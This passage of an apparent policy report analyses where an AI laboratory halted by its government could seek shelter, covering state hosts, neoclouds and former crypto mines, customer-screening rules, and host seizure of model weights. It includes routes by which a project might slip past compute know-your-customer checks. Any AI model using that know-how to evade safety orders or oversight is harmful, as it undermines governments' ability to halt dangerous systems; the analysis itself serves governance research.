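| Quiet recruitment | The know-how of a few people | Salaries, and occasional disputes over trade secrets |

Beijing would gain the most from giving the laboratory full shelter, but this would require tens of thousands of chips, and Washington would notice almost immediately. Full shelter would become more plausible if the truce collapsed, China had chips to spare and the laboratory's model was far better than anything Chinese companies had. Of these conditions, spare chips seem the least likely soon.

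Chinese companies already rent many chips in Southeast Asia, but the November rule was written to stop this. A laboratory that rented through a Chinese intermediary would therefore attract controls that might not apply if it rented under its own name. China could instead equip a data centre in a friendly country with Huawei chips, but DeepSeek could not get those chips.

Quiet recruitment of researchers is the most plausible offer. The recruits would join companies that already have chips, so nobody else would have to give any up. Recruitment also fits China's existing programmes, and Beijing could deny that it had sheltered anybody. Researchers can lawfully change jobs in most circumstances, but taking their employer's files with them may be illegal. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

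The halted project would not survive this recruitment, because the recruits would be working on somebody else's model. That might satisfy a home state that wanted only to stop one company. But if the state wanted to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system, a dozen well-chosen recruits could seriously undermine that goal, because they would know which methods had worked and which expensive experiments not to repeat.

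### The United States, India and the European Union as refuges

The United States would be a better refuge for Chinese developers than China would be for American ones. It has most of the world's AI chips, and the investors and customers that many founders leaving China want. A team that gave up its Chinese parent company and registered in the United States could rent chips that it could not get at home. It would still have to get past China's exit controls and American suspicion of Chinese researchers, which the Nvidia scandal has probably made worse. Beijing could also retaliate, but Washington would not have to take scarce chips from its own laboratories to supply the newcomers. As in the Chinese case, the most likely arrivals are individual researchers and founders.

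India has sometimes defied Washington, as in 2025, when it kept buying Russian oil after the United States added a 25% tariff to punish it. It also has many engineers and plans for large data centres, and it is not one of the five countries whose chip imports the November rule restricts. But India's public AI programme had only about 38,000 chips in 2025, and much of the planned capacity would belong to American companies or depend on them. Sheltering a fugitive laboratory would put one of India's most promising industries at risk without helping the whole economy as cheap oil does.

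The European Union would suit the staff better. It has reliable courts and pleasant cities, and most of the duties in its AI Act apply only once a developer puts a model on the market. It also plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly the size of the cluster in the earlier training example. But they would use mostly American chips, and a union that regulates AI more strictly than the United States would have little sympathy for a laboratory that had defied a safety order.

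European governments might react differently to an order like the June directive to Anthropic, which would have cut off Europeans because of their nationality. They also have some leverage, since chipmakers cannot produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Even then, they would probably negotiate for access to the model before offering to host its developer.

India and Europe would both be more useful to a project fleeing a government other than the United States. India could take in a laboratory that the EU had halted, or Europe could take in one that India had halted, as long as the United States stayed neutral.

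## Sanctions records and capacity estimates for Russia, Iran and North Korea

Under the host's decision rule, heavily sanctioned states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea have little left to lose by sheltering an AI project. All three would also gain a lot from a frontier model, because none of them has built one.

The argument fits Russia less well than Iran or North Korea. Russia wants the sanctions lifted, and in October 2026 President Trump struck a deal with President Putin to import diesel, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Russia could lose such deals in a quarrel over a halted American laboratory. Iran was at war with the United States in 2026, and North Korea trades mostly with China, so the United States has few economic threats left to make against either.

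But a willing host also needs chips, and these three have very few.

### How many AI chips Russia has

T1, a Russian IT company, has the best count of Russia's AI chips. It estimated that the country's commercial data centres use the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s and that companies have about 8,000 more on their own premises, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). By the American measure of chip performance, an A100 equals slightly less than a third of an H100, so Russia's roughly 18,000 A100s equal about 5,700 H100s, or about 1/3,000 of the world total.

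Russia may have more computing power than T1 counted. Bloomberg's *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (2024) found in trade data that an Indian drug company had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia in five months of 2024. At least 998 had H100s, normally eight to a server, for a total of nearly 8,000 chips. Their combined computing power exceeds T1's later count for the whole country. T1 may have missed chips that belong to the armed forces, or companies may not have wanted to declare sanctioned goods. The servers could also have gone on to another country.

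Spending figures give a rough ceiling for Russia's total. Suppliers' estimates of what Russian customers spent on AI servers in 2025 range from 30 to 60 billion roubles, according to CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026). The higher figure is about $760 million, which would have bought about 22,600 H100s at the Dell servers' price of about $270,000 per server. Adding these to T1's count and the shipments Bloomberg reported gives about 36,000. The real total is probably much lower, because prices have risen and many buyers choose weaker chips. Surveyed Russian companies most often use Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*.

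Russia gets most of its advanced chips through middlemen in third countries. In November 2026 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claimed that these deliveries had almost stopped, with single units arriving instead of thousands. Ukraine has an interest in making the sanctions look effective, and no independent count confirms the claim. The service also reported that Russian companies were renting computing power abroad because they lacked their own. If so, a foreign laboratory that moved to Russia would compete with them for the computing power available there.

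### What Sber and Yandex have trained

Russia's leading AI developers are Sber, a state-owned bank, and Yandex, best known for its search engine. Sber's GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 702 billion weights but uses only 36 billion of them for each token, according to Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* lists 14 trillion tokens of training data for the version before it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token, so

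6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3×10^24 FLOP.

This is less than a third of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about 1/165 of the frontier run in the earlier example. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, has claimed that a newer version is close to leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. But in late 2025 the best Russian model ranked only 25th in a public comparison of answers in Russian, according to *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

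Yandex has three supercomputers for training models. One, Galushkin, has 1,088 A100s in 136 servers, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. Yandex says the largest has 199 servers and the third has more than a hundred. If each server has eight chips, the three machines have at least 3,500 A100s in total, equal to about 1,100 H100s. They were among the world's 40 fastest supercomputers in 2021, but by June 2026 none was in the top 100.

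In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a Sber data centre and three Yandex data centres, including the two that housed these machines. Yandex says the supercomputers survived and that it is moving them to new sites, according to CNews. Satellite images show serious damage to the buildings, and Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, doubts that such fragile equipment could have survived intact. Nobody outside the company appears to have inspected the machines.

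The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, citing The Moscow Times. Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. An AI laboratory there would need to keep copies of its model weights elsewhere.

Russia has plenty of energy, though not always where the data centres are. Cryptocurrency miners and data centres had about 4 gigawatts of grid connections in 2025, mostly for the miners, according to TASS. That is far more than the 140 megawatts that 100,000 H100s would need. But Moscow and St Petersburg have about 80% of the country's data centres, and the Moscow region expected to add only 66 megawatts of capacity in 2026. Putin has approved a plan for data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, where disused mines might protect them from drones. Building underground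 adds about 40% to the cost, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*.

### Iran and North Korea

Much less is known about Iran's computing power. In 2021 Amirkabir University in Tehran unveiled Simorgh, a 0.56-petaflop supercomputer. Russia's Galushkin reached 16 petaflops the same year, nearly 30 times as much. Sharif University of Technology, also in Tehran, has led work on a national AI platform, but there is no reliable public count of its chips. Iran has long bought sanctioned electronics through traders in neighbouring countries, particularly the UAE. Its attacks on the UAE in 2026 have presumably made that harder.

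North Korea's AI research takes place mainly at Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology and state institutes. The country has obtained foreign electronics through front companies and across the Chinese border, but no public source gives a credible count of its AI chips. South Korean estimates put North Korea's annual electricity output at around 25 terawatt-hours, an average of about 3 gigawatts. A 100,000-chip cluster would use nearly 5% of that output.

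| State | Best public figure for computing power | Where the figure comes from | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 5,700 H100-equivalents, possibly several times more | Company estimates and trade data | Plentiful in some regions, scarce around Moscow |
| Iran | One 0.56-petaflop supercomputer in 2021; no chip count | The university's own figure | Recent summer shortages of more than 10 gigawatts |
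| North Korea | None | No public count | About 3 gigawatts on average, by South Korean estimate |

Iran or North Korea could have bought a few hundred chips without leaving any public trace, so the lack of a figure does not mean they have none. Tens of thousands would be much harder to hide.

### What a fleeing project could do there

No laboratory could train a frontier model with the chips known to be in these countries. By T1's count, the 5×10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example would take about seven years on every AI chip in Russia combined. Even with 36,000 H100s it would take about 13 months, and the Russian government would first have to take the chips from their owners and put them in one place. Russia once planned to build up to ten supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, but nothing on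 that scale has appeared in public.

A smaller run is possible. With all of T1's chips, a laboratory could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 51 days.

Russia could easily run a finished or stolen model. According to AI-Radar's *GigaChat rilascia modelli open source Ultra 702b e Lightning 10B*, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra needs only three standard Nvidia servers, which hold 24 chips in total. At the 10% efficiency assumed earlier, a tenth of the chips in T1's count, about 570 H100s, could serve about 700 people at once with a model that uses a trillion weights for every token, or nearly 20,000 with a model that uses 36 billion. This would be a small commercial service, but an intelligence agency could do a lot with 700 copies of a frontier model running continuously.

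Iran could probably manage something similar with fewer users, and North Korea might too, since a few servers would be enough.

Russia, Iran and North Korea can already download capable Chinese models for free. Many Russian companies use American and Chinese models rather than Russian ones, according to a New York Times report relayed by Glavcom. A sheltered model would therefore be valuable only for what it could do beyond the free ones, perhaps in hacking or weapons research, though that could be reason enough for a government at war to shelter the project.

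### Guests these states have taken

Russia has long tolerated "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints from foreign police, on the usual understanding that the criminals leave Russians alone. This is Russia's closest precedent for a compute haven, but these companies need ordinary servers, not scarce AI chips, and most are Russian businesses.

Russia's tolerance has limits. In January 2022 its security service arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil, saying it acted at Washington's request. In 2025 police arrested the managers of Aeza, a hosting company in St Petersburg, over a drug market that allegedly used its servers. An AI project could not count on protection either, because the government has never formally promised it.

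Edward Snowden, the American contractor who leaked secret surveillance files, reached Moscow in June 2013. He spent more than a month in the airport before Russia granted him temporary asylum, and he became a Russian citizen in 2022. President Obama cancelled a meeting with Putin over the case. Russia was willing to accept moderate diplomatic damage to shelter one famous person who needed only a place to live. The case does not show that sanctions make a state more willing to shelter fugitives, because Russia was still in the G8 in 2013 and faced few Western sanctions.

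Iran and North Korea have also taken in individuals. Monica Witt, a former US Air Force intelligence specialist, defected to Iran in 2013, and American prosecutors say officials there gave her housing and computer equipment. North Korea took in a group of Japanese radicals who hijacked an airliner in 1970, and some stayed for decades. A few AI researchers would be just as easy to house and could advise a state programme, though they would have few chips.

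Iran's treatment of Bitcoin miners suggests how it might treat a computing business. It began licensing them in 2019 to turn heavily subsidised energy into money that could cross borders. From 2020 miners had to sell their coins to the central bank, which wanted to use the coins to pay for imports. In January 2021, during a power shortage, the state electricity company cut off a 175-megawatt farm run by Chinese and Iranian investors, even though the farm reportedly had a licence. The farm used more power than a cluster of 100,000 H100s would. In May the government banned all mining for about four months, although it blamed unlicensed miners for most of the industry's electricity demand. It imposed another ban that winter.

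North Korea has sought technology and money abroad without inviting foreign companies in. Thousands of its IT workers have taken remote jobs under false identities, which a United Nations panel estimated earns the state $250 million to $600 million a year. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At the price of the Dell servers in Bloomberg's records, that would pay for more than 40,000 H100s, so North Korea's main obstacle is finding someone to deliver them. These figures come from intelligence and payment tracing. Russia ended the UN panel's work with a veto in 2024.

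None of the three states is known to have sheltered a foreign technology company from an order by its home government.

### What joining would cost the project

Economic sanctions apply to individuals as well as states. Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency developer, gave a talk in Pyongyang in 2019, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions, and was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Moving to North Korea or Iran to train AI models would go far beyond giving a talk. US sanctions on Russia are less complete, but the US barred its citizens from new investment there in 2022, and supplying an AI project there with controlled chips or software could also be a crime.

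Investors and customers would run similar risks. An American fund could not lawfully finance the project, and foreign banks that handled its payments could lose access to the dollar. The project's only large customer might be the host government. Russian AI companies raised only about $30 million in venture funding in 2024 or 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

AI businesses have tended to leave Russia. The founder of Yandex now runs Nebius, a company based in the Netherlands that rents out AI chips and has a contract with Microsoft. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that a company based in Russia could never have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global company wants Russian agencies to have access to its data. He adds that Iran's technology companies flourished under sanctions in the 2010s until members of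 the elite seized them. A founder facing prison at home might still move to such a country, but most of the staff would have better choices.

### If China supplied the chips

China could change this assessment more than any other state. Gref hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Sber has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). VTB, another Russian state bank, has tested a cluster of Chinese chips and reported good performance, but its deputy chief executive said importing such technology on an industrial scale was difficult, according to 24 Kanal. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

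If Beijing gave Russia 5% of the 750,000 AI chips that Huawei was reportedly making in 2026, Russia would receive 37,500. Assuming each did half the work of an H100, they would more than quadruple Russia's computing power by T1's count and cut the time for the frontier run from seven years to about 19 months. But that is more than twice as many Huawei chips as DeepSeek reportedly received, and Beijing would have trouble justifying the transfer to Chinese companies.

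China would have little reason to send scarce chips to Russia for a laboratory it could host itself. It might do so to influence the project while Russia took the blame, and Siberia has enough electricity for a large site. China could also stop the project later by withholding spare parts. Even a few thousand chips would make a large difference to Iran or North Korea, but supplying North Korea would breach UN sanctions that China voted for. A delivery of tens of thousands of Huawei chips to Russia would be the clearest sign that Russia had become a serious host for AI training.

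## Company records on neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners

A project looking for chips abroad might approach a company before a government. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips and are smaller than the big cloud firms. Several began as cryptocurrency miners, whose large power connections became valuable when AI developers ran short of electricity. Neoclouds could offer a fleeing project chips and power, but only the host state could refuse to extradite the project's staff.

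### Four companies that rent out chips

The table uses site data from Bitdeer (2026), annual results from IREN (2026), and announcements and press reports about Nebius and Nscale from 2025.

| Company | Sites | AI chips | Main AI customers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer (Singapore) | 1,752 MW in the United States, Norway, Bhutan, Ethiopia and Malaysia, nearly all for bitcoin | 720 in late 2025; 9,216 planned in Johor | An unnamed AI laboratory, through a company called Volta | $1.8bn of debt, a third of it owed to a related company |
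| IREN (Australia) | Texas and British Columbia; projects in Oklahoma, Spain and Australia | Nvidia deal covers up to 600,000 | Microsoft, Nvidia, an unnamed frontier laboratory | Loans from Blue Owl and clients of Pimco, two American investment firms |
| Nebius (Netherlands) | Finland, New Jersey and others | Reportedly over 100,000 for Microsoft | Microsoft, Meta | Shares and convertible notes; Nvidia is an investor |
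| Nscale (Britain) | Norway; projects in Britain, Portugal and Texas | About 200,000 promised to Microsoft | Microsoft | Aker of Norway, Nvidia and other investors |

All four companies depend on Nvidia and on large American customers. IREN's ties to Nvidia are especially close. Nvidia sells it chips, rents computing power from it under a five-year contract worth $3.4 billion, and has agreed to invest up to $2.1 billion in it. The investment vests in stages as IREN installs chips, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If Nvidia stopped supplying IREN, the investment would also stop vesting.

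### Forecasts and reported revenue

These companies have far less AI computing in operation than their announcements suggest. In November 2025, Bitdeer (2025) said that in its "most optimistic outlook" its AI business would be earning over $2 billion a year by the end of 2026. Its AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $20.4 million, according to The Block's *Bitdeer reports record Q3 revenue as net loss widens to $125.5 million* (2026). That is about $82 million a year, or 4% of the amount in the outlook. Bitdeer also reported a backlog of AI contracts worth about $2.9 billion.

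IREN claimed $1 billion of annualised AI revenue in late August 2026, which it calculated by multiplying the hourly price of its working, contracted chips by the hours in a year. It booked $70.5 million of AI revenue in the quarter to June, which annualises to $282 million. New chips installed over the summer may explain much of the gap, but IREN warns that booked revenue may be materially lower than the annualised figure. Over the full year, IREN still earned more than four times as much from Bitcoin as from AI.

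Bitdeer's quarterly figures are unaudited. The audited accounts in its annual report for 2025 show that its operations used $1.74 billion in cash that year. Auditors do not vouch for annualised revenue or for targets, such as the 350 megawatts of AI capacity that Bitdeer (2026) hopes to have by early 2028.

A fleeing project would therefore find few free chips at these companies. IREN's capacity for 2026 was largely sold out by August.

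### Turning a mine into an AI data centre

Bitcoin mining machines can perform only one kind of calculation, so they are useless for AI. The valuable part of a mine is its site, especially the grid connection. The owner has to replace or rebuild most of the rest.

A mining machine draws roughly 3.5 kilowatts. Bitdeer plans to put 128 Nvidia racks of 72 chips each in a 21.7-megawatt data centre in Johor, which averages about 170 kilowatts per rack. Such racks need heavy power cabling and liquid cooling. Unlike mining machines, chips used for training also need fast links to one another, and customers need good fibre connections to reach the site.

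Backup power also matters more for AI than for mining. A miner can slow down, pause or move its machines with few consequences, but AI customers usually expect guaranteed service and may claim penalties for interruptions, as Bitdeer explains in its annual report.

Bitdeer's conversions show how long the work can take. The table compares the dates Bitdeer (2026) gave in its February results with those it gave in August.

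| Site | Date given in February | Date given in August |
|---|---|---|
| Wenatchee, Washington (13 MW) | Late 2026 | None; it plans to redesign the site for newer Nvidia chips |
| Knoxville, Tennessee (86 MW) | Late 2026 for the first 37 MW | Third quarter of 2027 for the whole site, after a redesign |
| Tydal, Norway, first phase | Late 2026 | Late 2026 |

The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Lifts November Bitcoin Output as Mining Sites Begin AI Data Center* (2025) reports that work at Knoxville had begun by late 2025. That conversion will therefore take nearly two years if it meets the new date. According to AllMind's *BTDR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Bitdeer is considering building new AI halls beside its largest mine, at Rockdale in Texas, which would let the mine keep earning money during construction.

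IREN's recent three-year contracts imply that chips and related hardware cost up to roughly $40 million per megawatt of computing equipment. The contracts bring in over $20 million a year per megawatt, and IREN expects each to repay the hardware cost in about two years. IREN also wrote off $639 million in the year to June, mainly on mining machines it was retiring.

Miners accept these costs because AI pays so much better than bitcoin.

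| Use of the site | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Mining bitcoin (Bitdeer, second quarter of 2026) | $0.8m |
| Renting out a building with power (Bitdeer, Tydal) | $2.4m |
| Renting out AI chips (Bitdeer, Malaysia) | $17m |
| Renting out AI chips (IREN, recent contracts) | Over $20m |

The comparison is rough because the bitcoin figure is estimated from Bitdeer's electricity bill, while the others are contract values divided by the capacity the contracts cover.

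A partly converted cryptocurrency mine is much better suited to running models than to training them. A few racks can run a model on their own, and if they lose power, another site can take over. In Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, Ilman Shazhaev, who heads an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi, expects training to stay in dense clusters while more models run at smaller sites. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, but it fits the technical requirements. He cites Cassava Technologies, which is installing 12,000 Nvidia chips across five African countries. Each site could serve nearby users, but the chips would be hard to combine for a training run.

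After a full rebuild, the first two phases of the former cryptocurrency mine at Tydal will have 121 megawatts of computing equipment. At the density planned in Johor, that would be about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They could finish the 5×10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example in under four months.

### What a private host would risk

A fleeing project would need a great deal of cash before it could start. IREN's recent customers have agreed to prepay 45–55% of the cost of their chips. On the figures above, half the cost of the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be nearly $2 billion. A host would want at least that much upfront from a fleeing project, because the project might return home if its government lifted the order against it.

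The project could offer to pay more than the market rate. Suppose a host has contracts worth $4 billion a year, as IREN does for its 2026 capacity, and the project offers double the usual price for a quarter of that capacity. The host would gain $1 billion a year and put the other $3 billion at risk. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of losing its other customers is more than one in three. If most of those customers are American and the United States issued the halt order, the chance is probably higher than that.

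This calculation leaves out future chips. Bitdeer buys its AI chips through individual purchase orders, not long-term agreements, according to PolicyRisk's *What Bitdeer Technologies Group told the SEC could break it*. Nvidia could cut it off by declining the next order. Bitdeer is also headquartered in Singapore, so under the November 2026 chip rule its Malaysian sites need American licences for new chips unless the user is an American company.

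Lenders would be another obstacle. IREN pays about 6% on $3.6 billion borrowed to buy chips for Microsoft, but 9% on a $2.4 billion loan to buy chips for customers with weaker credit. A tenant under a halt order would be a much worse risk than any of these customers, and many lenders would refuse to lend at any interest rate. Loan agreements also commonly require borrowers to obey sanctions and export law, and let the lender demand early repayment if they don't.

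A host with property in the United States could lose that too. Nearly half of Bitdeer's online power capacity is in four American states. A host's executives would also have to be careful about travel, even to third countries. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home to China for almost three years.

As for host states, most of these risks would shrink if the halt order came from a country other than the United States.

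### Unlisted operators and remote mines

Bitdeer, IREN and Nebius are listed on Nasdaq in New York, so they publish accounts and American shareholders can sue them. They do not always name their customers. Bitdeer, for example, describes the final user at Tydal only as "a leading AI lab". But a listed company would struggle to hide a tenant that provided much of its revenue, especially one that had just fled its own government.

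An unlisted operator in a country with loose rules might have no American shareholders, lenders or customers, so it would have less to lose by accepting the project. But without those ties, it would also have trouble paying for AI chips or persuading Nvidia to supply them. Such operators publish very little, so they could have unreported AI chips at their mines.

Bhutan has the most power of this kind in the records. Bitdeer has 600 megawatts there, a third of its online capacity, and another 50 in Ethiopia. It lists only cryptocurrency as the use for these sites, while its AI projects are in Norway, Malaysia and North America. Bitdeer doesn't give a reason, but its annual report warns that hydropower in emerging markets can vary with the seasons. A fleeing project might tolerate this more readily than an ordinary customer. Bitdeer's larger site in Bhutan could power about 350,000 H100s,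 and a 145-day training run might fit into the wet season, when the rivers are high. Someone would still have to build the data halls and obtain the chips. Bitdeer developed its Bhutanese mines with the kingdom's state investment fund, so the government would almost certainly have a say in who used them. India, which buys Bhutan's surplus electricity and has great influence over its security, could also object.

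Ethiopia's state power company had supply agreements with 21 bitcoin miners by early 2024, all but two of them Chinese, according to Bloomberg. It later stopped taking on new miners. Paraguay attracted miners with cheap electricity from the Itaipú dam, then raised their tariffs in 2024. Its police have repeatedly seized machines from illegal mines. Both countries have treated miners as customers for spare power, and there are few signs that either would defend them in a dispute with another state.

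Equally little public information exists about Central Asia's unlisted cryptocurrency mines. Kazakhstan's best-known AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025 with Nvidia chips, belongs to the state, so a project that wanted to use it would have to deal with the government.

### Whether customer checks would find the tenant

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require companies that rent out computing power to vet their customers, much as banks must. Above a certain amount of computing, a provider would check the customer's identity, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was using their AI chips.

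Providers already have much of the information they would need, because they bill by the chip-hour, which is easy to convert into FLOP. On H100s running at the speed assumed earlier, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and the frontier run in the earlier example takes about 350 million. A provider would almost certainly notice a bill that large. Egan and Heim recognised that a customer might divide its work among several providers, and wanted providers to cooperate to detect this. Their proposal covered training models and left running them for later.

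In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without making the rule final. The chip rule of November 2026 instead requires chip suppliers to check whether a foreign data centre's customers have owners in China or other restricted countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

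These checks would miss most fleeing projects. A halted American or European laboratory with no Chinese owners would pass, even if the data centre answered every question truthfully. The rule would work better if suppliers also had to ask whether a customer was under a halt order, but governments would first need to publish a list of such orders.

Private hosts would probably recognise a laboratory that wanted tens of thousands of chips, and the larger listed companies would probably refuse it if Washington had ordered the halt. Hosts might easily miss a team that rented a few dozen chips under a new company name to run a finished model. If they found out later, they could at least cut off the team's access immediately, which a government cannot do with chips the team owns.

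## What a host could take from the project it shelters

A company that rents chips to a fleeing project can cut off its access, but a host government can also take control of the project's weights, equipment or staff (host-state capture). HavenCo and OTRAG both lost equipment to their hosts.

### The obsolescing bargain

The best-known theory of how hosts turn on foreign investors is the obsolescing bargain, from the economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A mining company is in a strong position before it invests, because it can go to another country. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the host can raise the company's taxes or demand a share. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

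A fleeing AI project would start with less bargaining power than a mining company, since few states might be willing to take it. It would lose more once its chips were installed, although it could still move them if another host wanted them and it could get them out. Its best protection would be its ability to train the next model, which the host could not seize as easily as a building. A host might therefore leave the project alone as long as each new model was much better than the last.

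Weights also differ from a mine in that a host can copy them and leave the original in place. SecurityWeek points out that an advanced attacker could do this without altering the original file, so the owner might never know.

This weakens the usual reason for restraint. A host may gain in the short term by seizing an investment, but it also has a long-term interest in good relations with investors, according to Thomas and Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. Suppose the weights are worth G to the host and the project's future cooperation is worth B. If the host seizes the weights openly, it gains G and loses B. If it copies them secretly, it loses B only if the project finds out and stops cooperating, which has probability p. Secret copying therefore pays if

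G > p × B

In an invented example, a host would gain $3 billion by taking a project's work and lose $10 billion if the project then stopped working there. Open seizure would leave the host $7 billion worse off, but secret copying would pay on average if the chance of losing the project were below 30%. A project with nowhere else to go might keep working even after it discovered the copy, which would make that chance smaller.

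### How often governments seize foreign companies

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted about 1,500 foreign-owned firms that developing countries took over between 1960 and 1976, a small minority of those operating there. Such takeovers became rare in the 1980s, when many governments were competing for foreign investment. They returned to some extent after 2000, mostly in oil and mining, in countries such as Venezuela and Bolivia. In 2023 Russia took temporary control of the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg while both were trying to leave.

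This record suggests that an ordinary foreign company faces a low risk of seizure in most countries, but a fleeing project would have less protection. Its home government would be unlikely to protest on its behalf. Investment treaties often let foreign companies take a host to international arbitration, but a project that had re-registered as a local company might no longer qualify as foreign. Tallies of seizures also leave out milder methods, such as punitive taxes, and could not include secret copying.

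### The means of capture

A host could start by legally ordering the project to hand over files or to get official permission for company decisions. Independent courts might limit such an order, which is one reason a project would prefer a well-governed host. But judges often defer to governments on national security, and in an authoritarian state they would offer little protection.

Police or soldiers could also seize the data centre. They would get the chips, but might not be able to run the system properly without the project's staff. A host that wanted a working laboratory would therefore do better to threaten a raid than to carry one out.

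The host could use its control of power and permits to pressure the project without seizing anything, for example by delaying a grid connection until the project shared its model. An idle data centre would cost the host income, but a similar loss did not stop Kazakhstan from cutting off power to its Bitcoin miners.

The staff would need residence permits, and the host could stop them from leaving, as China did with Manus's founders. Researchers whose home state had cancelled their passports would have very few places to go. However, keeping researchers in a country is easier than making them do good work, and news of an exit ban would put off new recruits.

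The host might instead demand shares. In the 1970s India made many foreign companies cut their stakes in their Indian businesses to 40%, and IBM and Coca-Cola left the country. A fleeing project could not credibly threaten to leave. A host with a sovereign wealth fund might not need to compel the project to give up shares, since it could ask for shares and board seats as a condition of entry.

Recruiting insiders would be the hardest method to notice. The project would probably hire local engineers, and the host could ask them to report what they learned. According to a report by the American research institute RAND, a company can keep weights in one place and guard them, but the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A host that had only the weights would still need this know-how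 to train a better model, and its recruits might take years to absorb it.

### Protecting weights from the state that controls the building

The main study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's security company. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 3 is meant for more advanced criminal groups or insiders. Level 5 is for a company that is a state's priority target, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

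The attacks in the study range from tricking employees to a military takeover, according to RAND's newsletter. A takeover is a remote danger for a California laboratory worried about foreign spies, but a sheltered project would have to take it much more seriously because its host's forces would already be in the country.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) began turning the highest security level, level 5, into detailed requirements. It defines this level as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, a cautious claim even for a company in a friendly country. Such protection would normally involve government help, for example to vet staff and catch spies, and a sheltered project would have to ask its host for that help.

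Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it, so that the owner of the data centre cannot read it. This is probably the most promising technical defence against a host. But in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection on current Intel and AMD processors. Chipmakers generally don't design it to stop physical attacks. A host state would have the physical access, skilled engineers and ample time to attempt one.

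A project could therefore make copying slower and easier to detect, but probably could not prevent it. Easier detection raises p, which may deter a host that values the project's cooperation, but would not deter one that was ready to take the weights openly. The project could destroy its weights as a last resort, but it would lose its own work and leave its staff facing an angry government.

### Arm's Chinese joint venture

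Arm, a British chip designer owned by Japan's SoftBank, lost control of its Chinese business without any formal seizure. Chinese investors had held 51% of the business since 2018 (Marzouk, *Arm finally ousts China CEO to clear way for IPO*). In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, for failing to disclose conflicts of interest, but he refused to leave (TechNode, 2022). Wu could ignore the directors and keep running the business because he had its official seal and registration documents (Bloomberg, *SoftBank, Arm Move to Retake Control of China JV, Oust CEO*).

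The stand-off lasted almost two years. On 29 April 2022, Arm (2022) announced that the board had appointed two new chief executives and that the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them as the company's legal representative. Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities supported the board.

Arm still did not control Arm China after Wu's removal. As Arm prepared to list its shares in 2023, SoftBank owned about 48% of Arm China and local investors, including entities linked to Wu, held the rest, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Arm China was also Arm's largest customer, accounting for 24% of its revenue in the year to March 2023 and 17% two years later, according to Arm's annual report.

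No public evidence shows that Wu was acting for the Chinese state, so the dispute was not host-state capture. But it shows how much control of a company depends on local paperwork. A sheltered project would need a local company to hold its lease, power contract and import permits, and officials could register a friendlier manager for that company without entering the data centre.

Arm kept some bargaining power because it developed new designs outside China, and Arm China depended on those designs for products to sell. A project whose whole research team lived in the host state would have no such advantage.

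### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

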